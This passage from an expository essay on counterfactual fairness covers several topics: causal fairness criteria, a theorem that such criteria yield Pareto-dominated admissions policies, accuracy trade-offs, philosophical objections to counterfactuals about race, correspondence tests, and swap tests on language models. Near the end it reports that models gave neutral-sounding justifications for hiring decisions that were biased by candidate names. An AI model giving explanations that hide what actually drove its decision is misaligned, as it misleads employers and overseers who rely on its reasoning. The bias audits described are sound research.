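Silva says that Rosenblatt and Witter's proof mistakes a mathematical construct for a real cause. In the example, admission is not a trait that a man would have kept as a woman. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with parity can fail to be counterfactually fair once a causal model is specified, but say that their theorem concerns an analyst who is free to choose the model. The theorem is therefore correct but weak, because the college's policy is fair under one model and unfair to everyone under another that fits the same records.

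The argument that counterfactual fairness implies parity is stronger than the reverse, but it also needs an assumption. In the previous section's university example, marking down only out-of-state applicants would be counterfactually fair, but women's admission rate would still be 4 points lower because more of them came from out of state. Kusner and colleagues identified conditions under which their definition implies parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that it does so in the Berkeley case if there is no confounding. A gap in overall admission rates would then show that the university was not counterfactually fair, even if every department treated men and women alike.

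Researchers still disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal rates between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) presents the equivalence as established, while *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) says that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily produce fairness between groups.

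Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, find that counterfactual fairness in their model is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same underlying ability. The college in the example fails this test, because among applicants who are good at maths it admits all the men and none of the women.

This equivalence depends on how the counterfactual is defined. The definition keeps a student's ability fixed but redraws her luck at random, so a woman whose homework was disrupted by a noisy neighbour might have had a quiet neighbour as a man. Equally able men and women must then face the same distribution of predictions, but an individual's prediction may differ between the actual and counterfactual worlds. The method also assumes that ability can be determined exactly from a student's record and group.

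### When a group criterion is enough

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the group criterion that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data became biased. They give three cases:

| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Two races commit crimes equally often, but the police record more of one race's crimes | Demographic parity |
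| Selection on the outcome | The data cover only people who had a lab test, which ill people and richer people are more likely to have | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | A bank has data only on its customers, and both race and finances affect who becomes one | Calibration |

Equalized odds compares the predictions for people in different groups who had the same outcome. Calibration compares the outcomes of people in different groups who got the same prediction.

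In the crime example, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only facts that race does not affect. Nothing else connects those facts to race, so its predictions have the same distribution for both races. In the lab test example, the way people are selected into the dataset makes wealth and illness correlated. A counterfactually fair predictor may therefore give rich and poor people different predictions on average, but not among people with the same illness.

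These results assume that the protected attribute does not affect the true outcome and that nothing in the model causes the attribute. They also assume faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel out exactly. The college with the two kinds of school violates faithfulness, because sex changes everybody's mark but the changes cancel in the totals.

Exact cancellation is unlikely in a predictor that nobody has adjusted. But Anthis and Veitch also suggest using methods that enforce group criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness, and a method that adjusts predictions until the groups match may produce this cancellation. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that two methods achieved similar fairness between groups but differed in counterfactual fairness, and attributes the difference to one method forcing the groups' predictions into the same distribution. It is therefore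 safer to use a group criterion to test for counterfactual fairness than to enforce one to achieve it.

### What would have happened without the decision

Another use of counterfactuals in fairness varies the decision instead of the protected attribute. It addresses a problem in error rates that arises because records contain outcomes from after people acted on a risk. When an intervention succeeds, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

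In this example, software flags patients at risk of a complication that a drug always prevents. Groups A and B each have 100 patients, 40 of whom would have the complication without the drug. In each group, the software flags 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. Doctors give the drug to two thirds of the flagged patients in group A, which prevents 20 complications, and to nobody in group B.

| | Group A, observed | Group B, observed | Either group, without the drug |
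|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the complication | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of them the software missed | 10/20 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Share of other patients it flagged | 32/80 = 40% | 12/60 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |

The software is equally good at finding the patients in each group who need the drug, even though its observed rates of both kinds of error are twice as high in group A. If a hospital adjusted the software to equalize the observed rates, it would become better at finding these patients in one group than in the other.

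Training new software on these records would be worse. Among flagged patients, 24% in group A had the complication, compared with 71% in group B. The software would learn to predict a much lower risk for group A from the same warning signs, and doctors who trusted it might stop giving those patients the drug that had kept them well.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes criteria that avoid this problem, citing Coston and colleagues (2020). One of them, counterfactual equalized odds, requires a decision to be made at equal rates across groups among people who would have the same outcome under a specified option. Here, the software must flag the same share of each group among patients who would have the complication without the drug. It must also flag equal shares of each group among patients who would not. The software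 meets both conditions.

The hospital can estimate these rates because they depend on only one potential outcome. In group A, 14 flagged patients did not get the drug, and 10 of them had the complication. If doctors chose which flagged patients to treat effectively at random, about 71% of all flagged patients in the group would have had the complication without the drug, the same as in group B.

Principal fairness, which Nilforoshan and colleagues attribute to Imai and Jiang, also takes account of what would happen with the drug. It requires equal treatment rates among patients who would respond in the same way. Suppose the drug could help only 20 of the 40 patients in each group who would otherwise have the complication. Doctors treat 20 of these 40 patients in each group, but they choose the 20 it can help in group A and the 20 it cannot help in group B. The treatment rate among these patients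 is 50% in both groups, but only group A benefits. This violates principal fairness because the treatment rate among patients the drug can help is 100% in group A and 0% in group B.

The stronger criterion is harder to check because it classifies patients by a pair of potential outcomes, and the data usually give only a range for the size of each class.

### Policies that do worse on every goal

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that both families of causal criteria lead to bad decisions. They imagine a college with a limited number of places that values graduates and diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

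u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group.

Members of the admissions committee may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, but none makes it negative. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if some other policy within the college's limit is better by every member's values.

To avoid being dominated, a policy must admit the applicants in each group who are most likely to graduate, down to a cut-off that can differ between groups. Otherwise the college could replace an admitted applicant with a stronger one from the same group, which would produce more graduates without reducing diversity.

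Counterfactual equalized odds almost never allows such a policy. With two groups, the college chooses two cut-offs. Filling its places and admitting applicants who would graduate at the same rate in each group is enough to determine both. The criterion also requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate. Those rates would be equal only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicant pool would make them unequal.

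The theorem extends this reasoning to principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions. For almost every population, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. The exceptions are negligible in a technical sense, similar to the way a randomly thrown dart has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

To illustrate this, the researchers simulated 100,000 applicants. Those in the underrepresented group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which left them less prepared and lowered their test scores. The college saw only race and test score. For each criterion, the researchers found the policy that best served the college's goals among those that met the criterion. In every case, another policy would have admitted more applicants from the underrepresented group and produced more graduates.

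Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. Suppose the highest chance of admission any applicant has under some policy is 30%. If the applicants with that chance had been of another race, they would have had various test scores, and counterfactual fairness requires their average chance across those scores to be 30% too. Since nobody's chance is above 30%, each of those scores must give a 30% chance. If any score is possible, everyone of the other race must have a 30% chance. The same argument in reverse gives everyone of the first race a 30% chance as well.

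If the college also considered something race does not affect, such as age, it could select by age but still not by test score. It would not need a lottery if race changed everyone's score by the same amount. For example, if race lowered each score by exactly 50 points, cut-offs 50 points apart would be counterfactually fair. The researchers think such uniform effects are rare.

The theorem also assumes that committee members agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on their order within each group, and that no large set of applicants is tied. It puts no lower bound on how much better the alternative policy is, so the improvement could be very small. The alternative generally takes race into account, so a college can adopt it only where the law allows that. The theorem does not cover counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that the share of rejected applicants who would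 have graduated if admitted be the same in each group. A policy can satisfy this criterion without being dominated, though not in the admissions example.

One possible reply is that fairness limits how a college may pursue its goals and does not have to serve them. Courts accept a similar limit when they exclude some illegally obtained evidence, even though this lets some guilty people go free. Silva, though not responding to this theorem, also regards counterfactual fairness as a constraint on the information a predictor may use, compatible with whatever objective the designer chooses.

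This is a reasonable answer to the general theorem, since almost any constraint involves some loss, but it is less convincing when the constraint requires a lottery. A defender would have to explain why a disadvantaged group should accept fewer places for the sake of a rule meant to protect it. Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead include diversity in the college's objective and choose the policy with the best expected consequences. They concede that it is hard to estimate those consequences and to find out people's preferences.

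### The cost in accuracy

A predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies counterfactual fairness perfectly but is useless. Between that extreme and an unconstrained predictor, accuracy usually falls as fairness rises, according to *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025). In both law school experiments, the counterfactually fair predictors were less accurate than the unconstrained one.

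The loss of accuracy also depends on which causal influences a designer removes. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), Plecko and Bareinboim divide the lost accuracy among causal paths and calculate how much removing each path narrows the gap between groups per unit of accuracy lost. They find that fairness and usefulness are "almost always in tension" on real datasets.

In some recent studies, fairness methods lost little accuracy. Robertson and colleagues found that FairPFN was about as accurate as an unconstrained predictor on both real datasets they used. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, a method labelled MNN greatly reduced the estimated effect of gender on prices, and was more accurate than one standard pricing model but less accurate than another. Arévalo and Oliva's averaging method cut differences in error rates between groups by up to 45% with little loss of accuracy,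 but it does not guarantee counterfactual fairness in the full causal sense.

Generali Lince and colleagues prove a limit on the extra prediction error. Their method finds a student's rank among equally able members of her group, then gives her the average of the predictions at that rank across all groups. If two equally large groups have predicted grades of 60 and 54 at the same rank, students at that rank in both groups get 57. When every prediction moves by 3 points, the average squared error rises by at most 9. In general, the extra error is no greater than the original unfairness, measured by how far the groups' predictions have to move to match.

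These comparisons usually measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Anthis and Veitch prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in biased data can be the most accurate predictor of any kind in unbiased data. This holds if the bias comes from selection on predictors, or from selection on the outcome when the outcome is equally common in both datasets. They tested this by adding a simulated protected attribute and three kinds of bias to a standard set of income records.

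| Bias added | Biased data: ordinary | Biased data: fair | Unbiased data: ordinary | Unbiased data: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

With measurement error, the fair predictor seemed to lose almost 6 points of accuracy, but it was nearly 2 points more accurate on the correct outcomes. It was still almost 5 points less accurate than a predictor trained on unbiased data. The theorem does not cover measurement error, because the best prediction then depends on how the errors arose.

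This defence fails when the protected attribute affects the outcome, for example when other people's prejudice makes a borrower more likely to default. Silva acknowledges that a counterfactually fair loan may then leave the borrower in debt. He suggests that governments or charities could share the losses, so that neither the borrower nor the bank bears the whole cost of the prejudice.

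## Can one ask how a person of another race or sex would have been treated?

To test a lender for counterfactual fairness, an auditor must work out what prediction a Black applicant would have received if she had been white. Some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers think this question has no answer, even for an auditor with perfect data, because nothing determines what the white version of her would be like. Others think it has an answer once we specify what we are changing, which could be her whole life, a few facts about her, or only what the lender sees.

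### Causes that nobody can change

The oldest objection comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if an experimenter could in principle change it. He and Donald Rubin summarized this as "No causation without manipulation". A researcher can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but nobody can assign a race to a loan applicant. Holland added that if such an attribute did change, the result would be a different person. In his view, someone who says that race caused a refusal can mean only that race and refusals are correlated.

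Another problem is timing, as Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. In a drug trial, researchers compare patients who were alike before the treatment. But a person has a race from birth, so her schooling, income, accent and neighbourhood come afterwards and may be effects of it. Holding these fixed leaves out part of the effect of race, but letting them vary means comparing people who have led different lives.

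Many researchers reject Holland's slogan. The moon, for example, causes the tides even though nobody can move it. The economist James Heckman says that Holland confuses the practical problem of estimating an effect with the theoretical question of whether the effect exists. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical obstacles are not decisive, but her own objection would apply even if we had a machine that could change people's race.

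### Race and sex as social positions

Kohler-Hausmann starts from constructivism, the view that history, not biology, created racial categories. In the United States, slavery, immigration laws and segregated housing and schools made certain physical features matter. On this view, skin colour indicates someone's race as a uniform indicates a soldier's rank. Race itself is a social position, with its own history, opportunities and stereotypes.

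This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to change a person's race and keep everything else the same. Changing only her skin colour and other outward signs treats race as a bodily feature like freckles, but changing everything that her social position has shaped leaves very little to hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay. Once we set aside each country's history, language and institutions, no "Germanness" is left whose effect we could measure.

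In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) state the objection in terms of causal models. They distinguish causes from constituents. Throwing a rock can cause a window to break, which is a separate event from the throw. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule but do not cause it. Removing one hydrogen atom doesn't show how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what remains is no longer water.

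Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose we draw a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Mass on Sundays, believe in the resurrection and accept the authority of the Pope. Structural causal models assume that we can replace one equation and leave the others alone, an assumption called modularity. We could therefore send all Catholics to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, and the model would predict that Catholicism otherwise stays the same and affects people's lives as it does now. They think this is a mistake about what Catholicism is.

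Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think causal models make the same mistake about sex. In the Berkeley admissions case, a causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex from its effect through choice of department. But they argue that part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people see mathematics as a male subject. If as many women as men applied to study it, being a woman would mean something different, and we could not assume that admissions staff would treat women as they do now.

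They add that without its social meaning, sex would not need special protection. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not like sex discrimination. It would become comparable if people with attached earlobes grew up hearing that they were unsuited to mathematics, and met the same attitude from employers and colleges. A model that reduces sex to a bodily trait therefore leaves out what makes discrimination wrong.

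This argument is convincing about changes to a whole society but less so about changes to a single person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can easily imagine one Catholic who rejects the Pope's authority. One more woman applying to study mathematics would not change what people think of the subject. Counterfactuals about a category can also make sense even if society created it. Citizenship is entirely a legal and social status, but we can ask whether a woman would have got a job if she had been a citizen, because people often become citizens without otherwise changing much. Race is harder because it affects so much of a person's life from the beginning. The objection is therefore strongest against counterfactuals that start at birth and recalculate someone's education and income, and weaker against those that change something just before a decision.

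### What view of race does a fair algorithm need?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to software. In their example, a lender's system refuses a mortgage to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 a year. The claim that she would have got the mortgage if she had earned $60,000 is easy to understand. The claim that she would have got it if she had not been Latina requires another version of Nora, and to describe her we need a view of what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three:

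- *Biological*: races are groups of people who share inherited physical features. We could then change Nora's race as a single variable, but scientists and philosophers have largely discredited this view.
- *Sceptical*: races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
- *Constructivist*: races are products of history and power. The concept is worth keeping because it helps people to fight injustice.

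They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with the first view. However, their reason for ruling out the third is weak. They say that a constructivist concept of race arguably cannot be varied for purposes other than fighting injustice, but checking whether a lender discriminates is a way of fighting injustice.

Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to answer a list of questions before using these counterfactuals, though they don't call for a ban. The questions include what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether their choice could impede efforts to reduce injustice. These questions would have been useful in the law school study by Kusner and colleagues, whose model included an arrow from race to test scores. A designer who had to explain that arrow might say that it represents unequal schooling and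 biased tests. Critics could then dispute a claim about schools and tests instead of one about an unexplained property called race.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

One reply to these objections, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study the decision-maker's perception of traits such as race and sex instead of the traits themselves. For a Black defendant, we imagine the same prosecutor reading the same file but believing that the defendant is white. An experimenter can change this belief by changing a name or a photograph, so the proposal satisfies Holland's requirement.

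Studying the effect of perceived race also deals with the problem of timing. According to Greiner's blog post *Timing Is Everything*, the natural starting point is the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. Analysts can hold fixed anything that happened before then, but they should be wary of holding fixed anything later, because the perception may have influenced it.

The US Department of Justice accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Latino drivers. One of its experts analysed 20,059 traffic stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected whether a driver got a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge, who ruled against the department in 2015, found the analysis inadequate because it did not account for differences such as how drivers behaved towards the police after being stopped. But if deputies are ruder to drivers they see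 as Latino, those drivers may respond less politely, and an analysis that held politeness fixed would then miss part of the discrimination.

This approach ignores disadvantages from before the decision. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that it depends on not blaming decision-makers for earlier events. If segregated schools lowered a Black applicant's test scores, a college that ignores race and admits by test score does not count as discriminating. The approach also doesn't work when decision-makers always know the race of the people affected. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of police chiefs deciding how many officers to send to each neighbourhood. They already know who lives there, so the comparison cannot start from a moment before they learned the residents' race.

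Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that it is also unclear what a perception of race includes. They cite studies showing that names typical of Black Americans lead people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. Suppose a researcher tells prosecutors that every defendant in an experiment has a clean record. If assuming a criminal record is part of perceiving a defendant as Black, the researcher has removed part of the effect of perceived race. If it is not, the researcher needs to explain why.

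Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suspect that researchers often make this choice on moral grounds, holding criminal records fixed because they think prosecutors may fairly consider them, and then present the result as the effect of race perception. This is a good reason to state the moral assumption, but the experiment can still be informative. Prosecutors may treat defendants of different races differently when they have to guess about their records, but equally when they know them. Both results are clear as long as the researcher reports what the prosecutors knew.

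### Fictitious job applicants

For decades, researchers have tested employers for racial discrimination by varying the perceived race of job applicants. In a correspondence test, they send employers made-up applications with randomly assigned names. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Some had names common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

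Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for about half of the responses that Black applicants lost.

Since researchers assign names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain these gaps. But names can suggest class as well as race. An employer who ignores Lakisha Washington may be assuming that she comes from a poor family. A researcher could choose Black and white names that suggest the same class, but if employers generally assume that Black applicants are poorer, the study would miss part of the disadvantage Black applicants face.

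The same qualification can also mean different things to an employer depending on the applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann points out that employers who know that schools are unequal may value a high school diploma less when they think the applicant is Black. The researcher could name a well-regarded, mostly white school on both résumés, but employers might then make other assumptions about a Black pupil at that school. Researchers who send testers in person instead of résumés face similar problems. In a study of car sales, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman chose testers of similar age, education and attractiveness, dressed them alike, gave them similar rented cars and trained them to follow a script. Even so, testers can differ in ways that researchers don't notice.

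Heckman also objects that the size and even the direction of a gap can depend on which résumés the researchers write. Suppose an employer interviews only people who are likely to be outstanding, and believes that two groups are equally good on average but that one varies more. If all the résumés are mediocre, the employer will think applicants from the more varied group are more likely to be outstanding, and will interview more of them. If the résumés are excellent, the preference could go the other way.

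Kohler-Hausmann still regards these studies as evidence of discrimination. In her view, they are persuasive because most people agree that applicants with the same qualifications should get the same response, whatever their race, and not because researchers have isolated the effect of race. To show that calling something discrimination requires a moral judgement, she imagines a man and a woman who apply for a job with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. If the employer prefers the woman, whether we call this sex discrimination depends on what we think workplaces should expect men and women to wear.

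People can also agree on the counterfactual but disagree about whether there was discrimination. In a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions policy, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 36% chance if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than a 95% chance if treated as African American. Kohler-Hausmann says that accepting these figures would not settle whether the policy was discriminatory, because we would also need a view about what a fair policy looks like.

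### Race as a bundle of parts

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest dividing race into parts, such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood, and studying those that researchers can change. A researcher can then show people different cues, or compare people of the same race who differ in one part, such as where they live. This approach fits constructivism better than treating race as a single fixed trait, and an employer or a landlord can learn from it which piece of information is making a difference.

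Researchers who do this no longer measure the effect of race as a whole, and the separate effects may not add up to it. Suppose a landlord rejects anyone who has a Black-sounding name or lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. He would still reject an applicant with both if we changed only her name or only her address, so each test would show no effect. Yet she would have got the flat if both had been different. The same problem arises with the two campers' fires, either of which alone would have destroyed the cabin.

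Kohler-Hausmann objects that a part of the bundle may have its effect only because it belongs to the bundle. A dialect can put off an employer because people associate it with a race, and might not in a society without that association. It is therefore risky to predict what effects the parts would have in a very different society, but a researcher can still measure how today's employers respond to a dialect.

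### Counterfactuals about a program

For software, another reply is to treat the counterfactual as a claim about the program rather than the person. In the simple audit described earlier, the auditor changes only the entry for race in a lender's data, so she doesn't have to imagine what the applicant would have been like. She can also see both results, whereas a doctor sees only the result of the treatment the patient received. If the program's answers vary randomly, she can run it many times on each version of the data and compare the averages.

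Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection does little to weaken this claim. They say it is easy to imagine telling a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but does not attend Mass, and observing the decision. They dispute whether the result is evidence about the separate causal powers of Catholicism and going to Mass.

But auditors who test only the program learn less. As in the earlier lending example, a program that scores people by income passes the test even if discrimination lowered a woman's income. The edited record may also describe an unlikely person. If an auditor changes the name on a résumé from Mary to John but leaves in the presidency of a women's engineering society, the program may react to the odd combination rather than to the applicant's sex.

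### Swapping names in prompts

Large language models made swap tests easy to run, because an auditor can edit a few words of a prompt and send it again. In an early example, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, and had people check them. They then varied the race and sex of the person in each scenario, either stating them outright or implying them through names and pronouns. They found that instructions to the model could largely remove bias in these simple tasks. In one instruction, they told the model it was really important that race, gender and age not influence the decision.

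Chatbots are harder to test because they write open-ended answers on many subjects. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI's researchers varied the name that ChatGPT had stored for a user and kept the user's first message the same. Since ChatGPT can answer the same message differently each time, they compared several responses for each name to look for differences in quality, harmful stereotypes and other biases.

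They acknowledged that this method misses some kinds of unfairness. Groups of users may differ in how they write and what they ask about, but the test gives every name the same message. If a chatbot gave worse answers to people who wrote in a particular dialect, swapping names would not reveal it. Names are also imprecise cues, because language models associate them with religion and age as well as race and gender.

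### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

The success of simple instructions in 2023 may have been misleading. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated the earlier kind of test, then made the prompts more like those an employer might use. They asked models to decide which job candidates to interview. Their materials included 111 real résumés from information technology workers, with names changed to suggest a different race or sex. The models included the commercial GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as open models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

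Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. Karvonen and Marks averaged the results over all four. For the realistic prompts, they added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some prompts, they also instructed the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

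| Prompt | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Short prompt with an instruction against bias | Minimal |
| With details about Meta | Up to 11%, in favour of Black candidates |
| All realistic prompts | Up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Realistic prompts, after editing the model's internal activity | Usually below 1%, always below 2.5% |

When gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, in every model and scenario. Human employers in the correspondence tests had favoured white names. Karvonen and Marks also cite a large study by An and colleagues (2025), which included job descriptions and locations and found race and gender gaps of only 1% to 2%. A 2024 benchmark they cite found bias against men. The size of a gap therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and Karvonen and Marks found that combinations of details could change it unpredictably.

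When Karvonen and Marks asked for brief reasoning before each decision, the models produced neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions. An employer who read the explanation for a single rejection would have had no reason to suspect that the name mattered. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared decisions on résumés with different names.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, suggested a Black candidate, while Georgetown University and Emory University suggested a white one. The models could infer race from the college and become biased. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but they accept that a college can also suggest prestige or academic focus,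 just as a name can suggest class.

To reduce the bias, they changed how the models processed race and sex internally:

1. They ran a model on simple invented scenarios about Black and white people, and averaged its internal activity for each group. They did the same for men and women.
2. They used the difference between the two averages to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to race or sex.
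3. When the model read a résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

The edit had little effect on the general abilities of most of the models. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and the Mistral model, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

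This comes close to applying Greiner and Rubin's proposal to a model, because it directly changes the model's perception of race, whichever cue produced it. The edit also reduced the gap between candidates from different colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using scenarios unrelated to colleges. They consider this their best evidence that the models were responding to race and not to prestige. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's question about perception still applies. If a model associates being Black with being poor, the direction for race may also partly represent class, and the edit would change both.

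### Interpreting a swap test

If a program fails a swap test, it responded to the cue that the auditor changed. Whether this was unfair depends on the task. Kasirzadeh and Smart note that doctors use race and sex in some decisions, such as whom to screen for prostate cancer. A medical chatbot that gave John and Mary the same advice about prostate screening would pass a swap test, but its advice would be worse than if it had distinguished between them. People agree much more widely that a name should make no difference in hiring.

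A pass means that changing the cue made no detectable difference for the records and prompts tested. This is useful evidence about software an employer is about to use, provided the auditor used the employer's own prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models that treated candidates almost equally under a short prompt stopped doing so when the prompt described a real company.

The auditor should also count how many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average gap. If the software always gives the same answer to the same prompt, she can count them exactly. Researchers studying patients can usually give only a range for how many outcomes would change.

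Small tests can miss rare failures. If an auditor swaps the names on 100 randomly chosen résumés and no decision changes, the swap could still change the decision for as many as about 3% of candidates (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 people for an employer with 100,000 applicants.

Even a very large test doesn't measure disadvantages already in the record. If discrimination kept a woman out of a good job, her résumé will be weaker under any name. To find out how much the discrimination harmed her, an auditor needs a causal model of her career, including the contested assumptions about what being a man would have changed.
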